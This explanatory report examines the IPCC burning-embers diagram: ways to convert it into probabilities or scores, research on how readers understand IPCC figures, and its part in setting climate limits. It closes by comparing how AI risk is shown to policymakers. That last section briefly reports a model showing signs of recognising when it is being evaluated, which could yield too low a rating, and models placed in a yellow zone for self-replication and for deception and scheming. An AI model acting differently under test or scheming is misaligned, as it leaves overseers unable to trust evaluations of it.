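To compare policies, the researchers also needed the probability of each amount of warming. Much of the uncertainty there comes from climate sensitivity, which is how much the world eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Their 2005 paper gives the standard formula for the final warming:

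Final warming = (extra heating from greenhouse gases ÷ extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide) × climate sensitivity

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.71 watts per square metre. If emissions lead to 3 watts per square metre, the final warming is about 1.2 °C with a climate sensitivity of 1.5 °C and about 3.6 °C with a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, the two ends of the range the IPCC had long given.

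Schneider and Mastrandrea drew climate sensitivities at random from three published distributions, ran a simple climate model with each sensitivity, and recorded the temperature in every year. The chance that an emissions path crosses a threshold is the share of runs that end up above it.

The 2004 article used a simple model of the economy and the climate, and also varied the economic damage from warming and the weight given to future costs. Under middling assumptions, the model's optimal policy, which works like a carbon tax, cut the probability of dangerous change from about 45% with minimal controls to near zero.

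A figure near zero is less reassuring if it refers only to a median threshold. The 2005 paper compares emissions paths in that way, with one line at the median of the curve. With invented odds for the warming, and the right-hand column of the table above, the difference looks like this:

| | Warming of 1.6 °C | 2.2 °C | 2.8 °C | Chance of passing the median threshold (2.0 °C) | Probability of danger using the whole curve |
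|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 78% |
| Tax | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 42% |

The 42% comes from multiplying each chance of warming by the probability of danger at that warming and adding the results (90% × 40% + 10% × 60%). The tax looks much more effective when measured against the single line, because that method treats 1.6 °C as safe even though two of the five embers are already red at that temperature.

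### Whose threshold?

Schneider and Mastrandrea also drew curves from single embers to represent people with different priorities. For a small island state or a conservation biologist, they used the ember for threatened systems, which gave a median of 1.2 °C above the temperature in 2000. For a rich mid-latitude country that cared mainly about abrupt global changes, they used the ember for large one-off events, which gave a median of 4.15 °C.

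Of the six greenhouse gas paths tested, five had a more than even chance of passing the island state's threshold by 2100, and the sixth had a 37% chance. None had more than a 5% chance of passing the rich country's threshold before 2200. The climate model and the emissions were the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of ember.

The choice of colour also matters. In the combined curve, danger starts at red, but the medians of the single-ember curves fall where yellow turns to orange, a level the paper describes as medium impacts.

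New evidence can overturn a result like the 1 in 20. Schneider and Mastrandrea noted that recent research on ice sheets already pointed to a lower threshold for large one-off events. In 2022 the IPCC's panel put the midpoint of that ember's move to red at 2.0 °C above pre-industrial levels, which is about 1.4 °C above the temperature in 2000. The 2005 paper gives the chances of passing 2.0 °C above pre-industrial levels because that was the European Union's limit. They are 45% in 2200 for a path that settles at 500 parts per million of greenhouse gases, and 78% for one that settles at 600.

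### Objections to the curve

The 2004 method needs exactly five thresholds, but the 2001 chapter warned that its temperatures "are not intended to define absolute thresholds".

The equal steps of 20% are harder to defend. They treat the five embers as equally important and as separate evidence, although the embers overlap and Schneider and Mastrandrea called them only "semiindependent". Someone who cares mainly about species would give one ember most of the weight. Someone else might become more cautious on seeing several risks at once and set a threshold lower than any of the five embers' thresholds, which no weighted average can produce.

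It is also unclear what would make the probability right or wrong. People can check forecasts of a 40% chance of rain by counting how often it rains after them. But if the 40% comes from two embers out of five being red, it is the share of reasons for concern that are red, and no later observation could show that the true figure was 30%.

Schneider and Mastrandrea concede most of this. They call the combined curve the simplest way to add up the embers, say it isn't their preferred assessment, and ask readers not to take the model's numbers literally. They wanted to demonstrate a method, and argued that anyone who combines the embers should publish the weights. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites the 2004 article as a demonstration that both scientific uncertainty and judgements about acceptable risk affect the limits people choose. The article is good evidence for that, but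 weak evidence for any particular figure, including the 45%.

### Scoring the colours from 0 to 3

The newer method scores undetectable risk as 0, moderate as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, but doesn't define any colour as dangerous. A 2015 report under the United Nations climate convention used this index for the five reasons for concern. Magnan and colleagues applied it in 2021 to the embers in the IPCC's special reports, and Marbaix and colleagues in 2025 to the embers for specific risks in the 2018 to 2022 reports.

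Between transitions the score stays at a whole number. Inside a transition it rises in a straight line. If an ember starts to leave level k at temperature a and reaches the next level at temperature b, then:

Score at T = k + (T − a) ÷ (b − a)

Where the panel gave a best estimate, the score at that temperature is k + 0.5 and the line has two pieces, which meet at that point. For example, the ember for unequal impacts turns from yellow to red between 1.5 and 2.0 °C, with a best estimate of 1.8 °C. At 1.7 °C it is two-thirds of the way from the start of the change to the best estimate, so its score is 1 + 0.5 × ⅔, or about 1.33.

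The scores for all five embers of 2022 are below.

| Ember | Score at 1.5 °C | Score at 2.0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened systems | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Extreme weather | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Unequal impacts | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total global impacts | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Large one-off events | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Median | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The extra half degree raises the mean by 0.6 and the median by a full level. Marbaix and colleagues find a similar gap in their much larger set, where the median rises almost twice as fast as the mean over this range. With only five embers, the median depends heavily on the middle one, which here is unequal impacts.

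### Why the mean misleads

If one ember scored 1.0 (moderate risk) and another scored 3.0 (very high risk), their mean would be 2.0, the score for high risk, which would describe neither of them.

The deeper problem is that the four levels are ranks. High is worse than moderate, but the definitions give no measure of how much worse. Marbaix and colleagues acknowledge that scoring moderate as 1 and high as 2 makes a high risk count for exactly twice as much as a moderate one. They also consider scores that grow quadratically or exponentially, and conclude that any choice will make the results partly arbitrary.

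The choice can change which of two places looks worse. Suppose region A has two moderate risks and one very high risk, and region B has one moderate risk and two high ones.

| Scores for the four levels | Mean for A | Mean for B | Worse region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 3.67 | 3.00 | A |
| 0, 2, 3, 3.5 | 2.50 | 2.67 | B |

The median risk is moderate in A and high in B under all three sets of scores, because the median depends only on the order of the levels. This is the main reason to prefer it. Half the risks are at least as serious as the median, and a mild risk doesn't cancel out a severe one.

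The median avoids only part of the problem. With two embers, the median is usually taken as their average, which brings back the meaningless 2.0. When the middle ember is inside a transition, a median such as 1.4 still depends on straight-line interpolation. The median also hides extremes. Region A's median would be moderate even if its third risk were the loss of its entire water supply, which a government would want to know.

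### The ceiling, and other things the index misses

The scale stops at "very high", so once an ember is purple its score stays at 3, however much hotter the world gets. In the 2025 analysis, a tenth of the risks have reached the top by 2 or 2.5 °C. Above 3 °C the mean falls below the median, because the risks at the top can no longer raise it. Marbaix and colleagues point out that some of this levelling off is real, because once a species is extinct, more warming can't harm it. But for other risks the harm keeps growing after the score reaches 3, so a levelled-off average doesn't mean that further warming is harmless.

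The same thing happens on a smaller scale at lower temperatures. The ember for extreme weather is fully red at 1.5 °C and starts to turn purple at 1.8 °C, so its score stays at 2.0 between those temperatures even though heatwaves get worse.

Missing data can move the average too. The embers in the 2018 report stop at about 2.5 °C, so they drop out of the calculation above that. If three embers have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the one scoring 1 ends at 2.5 °C, the mean jumps from 2.0 to 2.5 without any change in risk. Marbaix and colleagues found small jumps like this in their own averages, and they print the number of embers along the top of the graph.

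This way of counting also gives more weight to risks that appear in several chapters. Water scarcity that is high in four regions counts four times in the regional average, but it would be only one ember in a global chapter. This may partly explain why the regional average is about half a level higher than the global one near 3 °C.

Interactions between risks are the most serious omission. Two regions might each face a moderate risk to their harvests, but if both harvests failed in the same year, food prices could rise far more than if only one had failed. Because the index averages scores, it includes such effects only if the panel that assessed an ember had already considered them. Marbaix and colleagues expect that interactions may amplify impacts at every level of warming.

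A single score per ember also can't show that communities rate the same loss differently.

### Calculations the diagram can bear

A useful test is to replace 0, 1, 2 and 3 with any other rising numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. Counting the risks that have reached a given level passes this test. At 1.5 °C, about a third of the risks in the 2025 analysis are at least halfway from moderate to high, and a little under a tenth are at least halfway from high to very high. Researchers used the same arithmetic in 2004 when they counted how many of five embers were red, but Marbaix and colleagues report a share of the assessed risks and don't call it a probability of danger.

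A median is a reasonable summary when it falls on a whole risk level and comes from many embers, but comparing medians needs some care. The 2025 analysis finds that high adaptation lowers the median risk for human systems at 2 °C from high to moderate. But the IPCC assessed a different selection of risks for the embers that assume high adaptation, which may explain part of the gap.

Analysts can also use the diagram to state a clear probability, provided that the probability is for warming and they name the ember and the colour. For example, they could say that a path has a 45% chance of passing the temperature where the risk from large one-off events is halfway through its transition to high. Repeating the calculation for the start and end of the transition shows how much the blurred band affects the probability.

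Comparisons between emissions paths are more reliable than the probabilities. In the 2005 model, a path that settles directly at 500 parts per million has a 45% chance of being above the European Union's limit in 2200. A path that overshoots to 600 before returning to 500 has a 55% chance of being above the limit in that year, and a 77% chance of having exceeded it at some point. If one path is warmer than another at every climate sensitivity, it is more likely to cross any threshold, so disagreement about the colours doesn't change which path is riskier.

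Averaging the scores requires a figure for how much worse red is than yellow, and the IPCC's definitions don't contain one. The average is therefore not meaningful, and neither is any calculation that weighs the cost of a carbon tax against a fall in it.

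## Do readers understand the diagram, and has it changed policy?

Ministers will look at the embers diagram for a minute or two, and it helps them only if they take from it roughly what the IPCC meant. Researchers have tested several other IPCC figures on officials, students and the general public, with mixed results, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether readers understand the embers. Negotiators have used the diagram to argue about how much warming to allow, but the 2 °C limit is older than the diagram, and the demand for 1.5 °C had other grounds.

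### Officials who misread a graph

People who work on climate policy can misread an IPCC graph and still feel sure they have understood it. In *When IPCC graphs can foster or bias understanding* (2020), Fischer, van den Broek and colleagues tested 110 such people from 54 countries on two graphs from the health chapter of the IPCC's 2014 report. Of the 110, 67 worked for governments or intergovernmental bodies and 43 for non-governmental organisations. The researchers gave the same test to 33 junior diplomats at the German foreign ministry.

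One graph shows how much climate change would harm health in eight areas, including undernutrition and heat, and how much of that harm adaptation could prevent. The other shows how often each region will have extreme heat by the middle of the century, but its bars are shorter where the heat will be more frequent. Readers answered one multiple-choice question about each graph, with four options, and could look at the graph as they answered. The table shows how many got each question right.

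| | Policy professionals | Junior diplomats |
|---|---|---|
| Larger values mean more harm | 76% | 85% |
| Smaller values mean more harm | 41% | 46% |

The paper's discussion section gives 47% instead of 41%, but both are under half. The most common wrong answer about heat was northern Europe, which has the tallest bars of the four regions but the smallest increase in extreme heat. Only half of the policy professionals who were completely certain of their answer about heat were right.

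The survey probably overstates how well people understand the IPCC's graphs. Only 11% of the 1,036 people invited finished it, and Fischer and colleagues expect that those who did were more motivated and better at reading climate graphs than those who didn't. The two graphs also differ in more than the direction of their bars. The heat graph has a world map of urban growth and an uneven scale, which may have caused some of the errors.

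The embers avoid the worst feature of the heat graph, because moving up a bar always means more warming and more risk. But tests of the health graphs don't show whether readers understand the embers' other features, such as colours that blend into each other and white that means "undetectable" rather than "safe".

Fischer and colleagues also asked people, before and after they saw the graphs, how much climate change can affect health and whether heat extremes will increase. Neither group's answers changed noticeably, so readers can understand a figure without changing their minds.

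### What the American public made of the 2021 figures

Battocletti, Romano and Sotis (2023) reached a more positive conclusion in *People can understand IPCC visuals and are not influenced by colors*. In their first experiment, 977 Americans looked at figures from the summary of the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science. They correctly answered about 70% of the questions about maps showing where heat, heavy rain and drought have already increased, and did equally well on maps of future rainfall.

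This is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the nine questions about the first set of maps were true or false, and someone who guessed every answer would score about 44% on average. On two of the questions, readers did about as well as a coin toss. One asked whether heavy rain had increased in most regions, and 49% got it right. The other asked them to compare the number of regions with medium confidence that humans had contributed to the change, and 53% got it right.

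The question about confidence is the closest anyone has come to testing part of the embers, because the maps also mark confidence with dots. If half the readers can't use the dots on a map, many may also miss the one-dot difference between a weakly supported move to purple and a well-supported one. But the map question required counting across regions, which is harder than reading the dots beside one ember.

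The second experiment tested 1,169 readers on a graph of five possible paths for carbon dioxide emissions. About 79% could read off when the highest path would reach a given level, but only 40% could use the graph to make a prediction. The average score was 2.4 out of 6. The embers also require some reasoning beyond reading a value, because a reader has to combine them with a temperature path to learn when a risk might arrive.

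### Does red frighten people?

According to press reports, some governments found the embers too unnerving in 2007. Battocletti and colleagues tested whether colour has this kind of effect. In the first experiment, half the readers saw the IPCC's own colours, in which green marks an increase in rain but a decrease in drought, and the other half saw red for every increase in extreme weather and green for every decrease. In the second, one group saw the emissions graph as the *Financial Times* had printed it, with the worst path in light blue, and the other saw it in the IPCC's colours, with the worst path in dark red.

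Across the full samples, colour made no significant difference to how well people understood the figures, how worried they were about global warming, or which policies they supported. But readers who identified as Republicans understood the maps better in red and green, and those who saw the recoloured maps wanted both larger subsidies for fossil fuels and a carbon tax. These two preferences conflict, and party was one of several groupings the researchers checked, so the policy result may be due to chance.

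The experiments are some evidence that red alone doesn't alarm people, at least in a country where most adults have already made up their minds about climate change. They are weaker evidence about the embers, which show risk only through colour. The emissions graph still works in other colours because its lines carry the information.

### Graphs that look scientific

The embers usually appear beside a graph of possible future temperatures, a type of graph that readers also misunderstand. McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, studied how people read the IPCC's graph of warming under different emissions scenarios. Readers tended to attribute the spread of temperatures to uncertainty in the climate models and to overlook how much of it depends on future emissions. Someone who makes this mistake could conclude from the embers that scientists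 don't know whether the world will reach the purple, when much of the answer depends on what governments do.

*The scientific veneer of IPCC visuals* (2016), by the same three researchers, examined which words novice readers associated with four images from an IPCC summary and two infographics from the internet. The IPCC images gave readers a sense of confidence, while a well-designed infographic left them less confident because it looked less serious, so the researchers warned IPCC authors to be careful with infographics. The experiment measured readers' impressions of the images, not whether they understood them. It suggests that people may trust a figure partly because it looks scientific, which is a concern for a chart whose colours represent judgements.

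Harold, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 IPCC authors for *Communication of IPCC visuals*. Nearly all of them had worked on the summary of the 2013 volume on physical science, which contains no burning-embers diagram. All 18 described the figures as aimed at technical specialists in government. One said of the summary that "it says for policy makers, but actually I think it's for policy analysts". Seventeen thought readers needed text or a spoken explanation to make sense of the figures. No communication specialist had been directly involved.

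Harold and colleagues then had 38 undergraduates rank the ten figures from easiest to hardest. The authors predicted the students' ranking fairly well, and a computer measure of visual clutter did about as well. The main surprise was a graph of warming against total carbon dioxide emissions, which 15 of the 18 authors considered the most important for policy. The authors expected students to find it among the hardest, but the students ranked it in the middle. Harold and colleagues suspect that the students judged it by its simple appearance without grasping the content. The embers could easily produce the same false confidence, since five coloured bars look simpler than the definitions behind them.

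The students ranked how hard the figures seemed, which isn't a test of understanding. Carbon Brief's *Six tips for creating a good climate change graphic* describes another evaluation that didn't measure understanding. Researchers changed the colours of an IPCC graphic and moved its caption into the picture, and 80% of a panel of 20 climate researchers and other experts preferred the new version. Experts' preferences are weak evidence about what a minister will understand.

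### Newer tests and an untested chart

The IPCC has since changed how it makes its figures. It brought in designers and cognitive scientists to help draft those for its 2018 report on 1.5 °C. Morelli, Johansen and colleagues (2021), who took part, describe the process in *Co-designing engaging and accessible data visualisations*. *A Constructive Scientific Methodology to Improve Climate Figures from IPCC* (2025) proposes another procedure, intended to build a "chain of trust" among the people who make and use a figure.

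The largest experiment on decision-makers so far comes from IWM, a German research institute that studies how people learn from media. Its paper *Improving decision-makers' understanding of figures in IPCC reports* reports two studies with 690 people who work on climate change in more than 50 countries. The researchers redesigned IPCC graphs using four principles from cognitive science. Readers understood the graphs better when height and direction matched the meaning of the numbers, and when each graph had one main message. A single message also made them better at judging whether they had understood. Guiding readers towards the right inference and matching the picture to their expectations had no clear effect.

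A single row of embers does well on both of the principles that worked, but the published figures often don't. The 2023 version combines the five reasons for concern with temperature paths, the 2014 embers, and further embers for ecosystems, coasts and regions. Each addition is useful to specialists, but together they give readers a lot to take in.

Testing how well readers understand the burning-embers diagram wouldn't be expensive, and earlier research suggests what to ask them. The table lists five points that readers could get wrong and the closest evidence on each.

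| Possible misreading | What the diagram means | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| White means safe | Nobody has detected an impact and traced it to climate change | None from readers; the authors avoided green to prevent this |
| Two red embers mean equal harm | Both risks meet the same definition | None |
| Fewer dots mean less risk | The evidence for the transition is weaker | About half of readers got a question on confidence marks wrong in 2023 |
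| The range of future temperatures is all scientific doubt | Much of it depends on emissions | Readers made this mistake in 2015 |
| The colour changes at an exact temperature | The change is gradual | Two researchers converted the colours to exact thresholds in 2004, knowingly |

### Colour scales as warnings

Many fields use colours to rank risks, and their experience shows some ways this can fail. The most common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell is coloured, usually green, yellow or red, and organisations use the colours to decide which hazards to deal with first.

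In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. A matrix can also give a smaller risk a more alarming colour than a larger one.

Suppose, for example, that in a risk matrix a chance below 10% is low and one above 50% is high, while a loss between $1 million and $10 million is medium and anything larger is high. Hazard A has a 9% chance of costing $100 million, an expected loss of $9 million, but its low likelihood and high severity put it in a yellow cell. Hazard B has a 60% chance of costing $2 million, an expected loss of only $1.2 million, but its high likelihood and medium severity put it in a red cell. A manager who follows the colours will deal with B first, although A's expected loss is more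 than seven times as large.

The embers can't go wrong in exactly this way, because the panel judges the whole risk instead of looking up a cell. But their four risk levels are also coarse, so a bad risk and one several times worse can both be red. The 2019 ocean report came closer to a matrix with its coastal embers, which it made by adding up scores and dividing the total into colours.

The United States used a colour scale to warn the public about terrorism for nine years, then dropped it. The scale, introduced in March 2002, had five levels, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). The national level never went below yellow. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 found that the public had little confidence in it. When Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, announced its end in January 2011, her department said the colours often gave people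 little practical information. The alerts that replaced it that April have no colours. They describe a particular threat and what people can do about it, and they expire on a set date.

The alert was a worse tool than the embers because it had no measured scale and the intelligence behind it was secret. A citizen who saw yellow turn to orange couldn't find out what had changed or check afterwards whether the change was justified. An ember gives a temperature for each colour, and a reader can look up the studies behind it. The embers also show many levels of risk at once, so they remain informative even though warming has already passed most of the white.

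They do share the alert's other weakness, that a colour doesn't tell anyone what to do. For the IPCC this is deliberate, because its reports aren't supposed to prescribe policy. Someone else has to connect the colour to a decision, and in climate policy that has mostly meant choosing a temperature limit.

### A limit older than the diagram

The 2 °C limit came before the burning-embers diagram, which first appeared in 2001. Vellinga and Swart argued for a target in 1991 using a traffic-light chart, which later influenced the diagram's design, although the IPCC team rejected its green. They wrote that the world should go for the green light and "fully avoid the red light", which meant keeping warming "well below 2℃" and sea-level rise well below 50 cm. Mahony and Hulme describe this as the first use of a maximum temperature to frame a target for global climate policy. European Union environment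 ministers adopted 2 °C as their limit in 1996.

The 2001 embers for threatened systems and extreme weather turned red at around 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, which seems to support the 2 °C limit. But the panel already knew of another chart that turned red at the same temperature, so the agreement may not be independent. The other three embers turned red at 3 °C or more, so the panel didn't simply copy that chart. A government that wanted a looser limit could have pointed to those three embers.

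Governments worldwide adopted the 2 °C warming limit at the Cancún climate conference in 2010. The latest IPCC report at the time, from 2007, had left the diagram out of its summary. The diagram was still circulating, and Mahony and Hulme list reproductions by Greenpeace, a food-security website and the United Nations Environment Programme, so negotiators may well have seen it. But the IPCC had no current, government-approved version, so negotiators evidently didn't need one to agree on the limit.

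This makes it hard to accept the strongest claims for the diagram's role, such as the one in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, the article on climate targets, that it played a critical part in establishing the idea of a temperature limit. It is plausible that the diagram had a more modest effect. By plotting very different harms against one temperature scale, it made it seem natural to discuss the danger of climate change as a number of degrees, although the number itself predated the diagram.

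### The case for 1.5 °C

Small island states had been calling for a limit of 1.5 °C since before the Copenhagen conference of 2009, arguing mainly that a rising sea would make some of their countries uninhabitable. A global chart of risk adds little to that argument. Mahony and Hulme cite the geographer Diana Liverman's criticism that the diagram hides where the impacts fall, and where they fall is what an atoll's government wants to discuss.

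In Cancún, governments agreed to review whether to strengthen the 2 °C limit, rather than adopt the 1.5 °C limit the island states wanted. The scientific part of the review was the structured expert dialogue, a series of meetings from 2013 to 2015 at which negotiators questioned scientists, including IPCC authors. The diagram returned to the IPCC's reports in March 2014, while the dialogue was under way.

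The dialogue is the clearest case of the embers diagram being used as evidence in a negotiation. Its final report, in 2015, scored the five reasons for concern from 0 to 3. The report rejected the idea that 2 °C is a guardrail below which everyone is safe. It recommended treating the limit as a line to defend, while preferring less warming. It was more cautious about 1.5 °C because the science was less robust, but it advised pushing the line as low as possible.

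The diagram makes it difficult to defend 2 °C as a safe guardrail, because several bars are already yellow or red below that temperature. It is much less useful for choosing 1.5 °C over 1.7 °C, because the colours change gradually. It could persuade a negotiator that less warming is better, but the exact limit has to be chosen on other grounds.

In December 2015 governments agreed in Paris to hold warming to "well below 2 °C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. "Well below" is close to what Vellinga and Swart had written 24 years earlier. Zommers and colleagues write that IPCC reports informed the goal by indicating increasingly high risks, and limited capacity to adapt, beyond 1.5 or 2 °C. Harold and colleagues describe the 2014 report as widely acknowledged as instrumental in motivating the agreement. Both statements credit the reports as a whole without mentioning the diagram.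 Many of the Zommers group had also written IPCC reports, so they aren't disinterested.

These documents contain no evidence that the embers decided either limit. Most likely, the island states put 1.5 °C on the agenda, the expert dialogue discredited the argument that 2 °C was safe enough, and a coalition of vulnerable and richer countries secured the 1.5 °C wording in Paris. The embers helped the dialogue reach its conclusion, but it also had a great deal of other evidence about coral, sea level and crops, and might have reached the same conclusion without the diagram.

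To tell whether the diagram changed policy, researchers would need to know what negotiators would have done without it. Interviews could help, especially with delegates who changed their position during the dialogue, but nobody seems to have published any.

### After Paris

Policy has also influenced the diagram. At the Paris climate talks, governments invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming, which led to the 2018 special report and its own embers diagram. That report prominently compares 1.5 °C with 2 °C because politicians had already made 1.5 °C a goal.

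Governments approved the report's summary, including the embers diagram, in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to a sentence that would "welcome" the report. The conference welcomed only its "timely completion". All four countries belonged to the IPCC, which had approved the summary by consensus, but they still resisted its use in a negotiation.

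In 2020, Zommers and colleagues expected the next set of IPCC reports to inform the first global stocktake, the review of progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The stocktake took place in 2023, the year the IPCC published its synthesis report with the current embers. The governments' decision, adopted in Dubai that December, cites the synthesis report's findings on emissions but doesn't mention the embers. It also recognises that the impacts of climate change will be "much lower" at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C, a phrase governments had already agreed on in Glasgow in 2021.

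## How is AI risk shown to policymakers now?

Nobody appears to have published a burning-embers diagram for AI, or a proposal to draw one. Policymakers who want a quick picture of AI risk instead find levels that developers assign to their own models, traffic-light zones, letter grades, a clock, and a long international report in prose. Several of these use colours or ranked levels, and some are based on measurements, but none shows how each kind of risk would grow along a measured scale.

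### A survey of 24 risks

The closest counterpart to the burning-embers diagram is a survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how much harm they expected from 24 kinds of risk between 2025 and 2030. They used three rounds of the anonymous Delphi method, which the IPCC's land panel also drew on.

The experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk in their own field. Catastrophic means, for example, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this for a "business as usual" future, in which companies and governments take no new measures against AI risk, and a "pragmatic mitigations" future, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business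 as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

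The ranking means little because the top five differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale. The severity scores are also averages of ranks, a weakness they share with the averaged embers. The probabilities are more informative, although Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Like the embers, the survey uses one set of definitions for all the risks, gives each risk a separate entry, and has two levels of response. But it has no scale for how advanced AI is. Every answer refers to the same five years, and each expert had to imagine how far AI would advance in that time. If AI advances faster than they assumed, a reader can't move up the chart to see what the same experts would expect.

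The colours in the study's charts have other meanings. One chart colours risks from red to yellow by how many experts put them among their three greatest worries. Weapons and cyberattacks are the reddest, at 26.8%. The top risk on such a chart would be red even if every expert thought all 24 risks were mild. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this chart but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own expertise, or about things the severity scale leaves out.

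The definitions are public, so readers can check them. A catastrophe starts at $100 billion in losses, but the level below it, severe, stops at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss seems to fit neither. The thresholds of 1 million deaths and $100 billion are equivalent only if a death counts as much as a $100,000 loss, but American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh regulations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not match.

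### Levels that developers set

In December 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a scorecard as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The scorecard had four rows: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each row, before and after adding safeguards, and the highest rating became the overall one. It committed to releasing only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards. In August 2024 it rated its GPT-4o model medium overall, because the model scored medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin, and low in the other three rows.

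OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium levels, removed persuasion, and kept High and Critical for three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could open up new routes. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Taken literally, this definition equates one victim with a loss of roughly $100 million, a thousand times the figure implied by the Delphi survey's thresholds. Probably neither team meant to put a dollar value on a life, but the same word on two charts can describe very different amounts of harm.

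The revision made the framework simpler to apply, but models below High no longer get a level, so readers can't see a category move from Low to Medium before it reaches High.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, was the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the announcement, explains that a skilled researcher can take weeks to find one unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser, and about as long again to turn it into a working attack. According to OpenAI, Astra does both without step-by-step instructions. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

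The preparedness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, starts on page 71, so a policymaker wouldn't find it quickly.

In November OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's ratings of both models as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is also OpenAI's first publicly released model rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section for each category and distinguishes the tests used for the ratings from those that are only informational.

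The cybersecurity rating didn't change between September and November, though the capability increased. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models are rated Critical, the framework's highest level. The embers also have a top level, purple, but a reader can still see how far a given temperature is above the point where purple starts.

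The levels also describe what a model could do, not how much danger it poses to the public. OpenAI tightened its default restrictions because its own tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models help to find and exploit software flaws, and it acknowledges that they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. So the models are more capable, but ordinary users get less help from them. The 2023 scorecard was better suited to showing this because it gave ratings before and after safeguards.

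Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A model just below a threshold gets the same result as one far below it. On a burning-embers diagram, a case like this would fall in the blurred band between two colours.

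Developers and the IPCC also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. In 2025 several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A risk that nobody can yet demonstrate or rule out would be white on the IPCC's scale but might count as High on OpenAI's. The developers' rule is more cautious, which makes sense for a harm that might occur only once and on a huge scale, but it means that a High rating isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed.

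The ratings are mostly the developer's own. OpenAI does use outside testers. One of them, the security firm Irregular, found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved its 15 hardest challenges, which involved fully protected targets. OpenAI has also begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's weekly AI news review, *AI #197*. But OpenAI decides what rating the results justify. The tests may also be getting less reliable, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves differently in a test could get too low a rating.

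### Traffic lights in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, uses colours to show AI risk. The idea goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), named after a 45-degree line on a graph of AI capability against safety, along which the two grow together. The paper proposed a "red line" for extreme risks and a "yellow line" as an early warning before it. Models above the yellow line would need stricter assurance than the basic tests required below it. The paper called for a scientific consensus on where to set the lines.

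In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise, turned this into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on its development or release. For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework lists public benchmarks for testing this, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

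*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the same laboratory, gives results for a range of models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Several models that reason step by step were in the yellow zone for self-replication and for deception and scheming.

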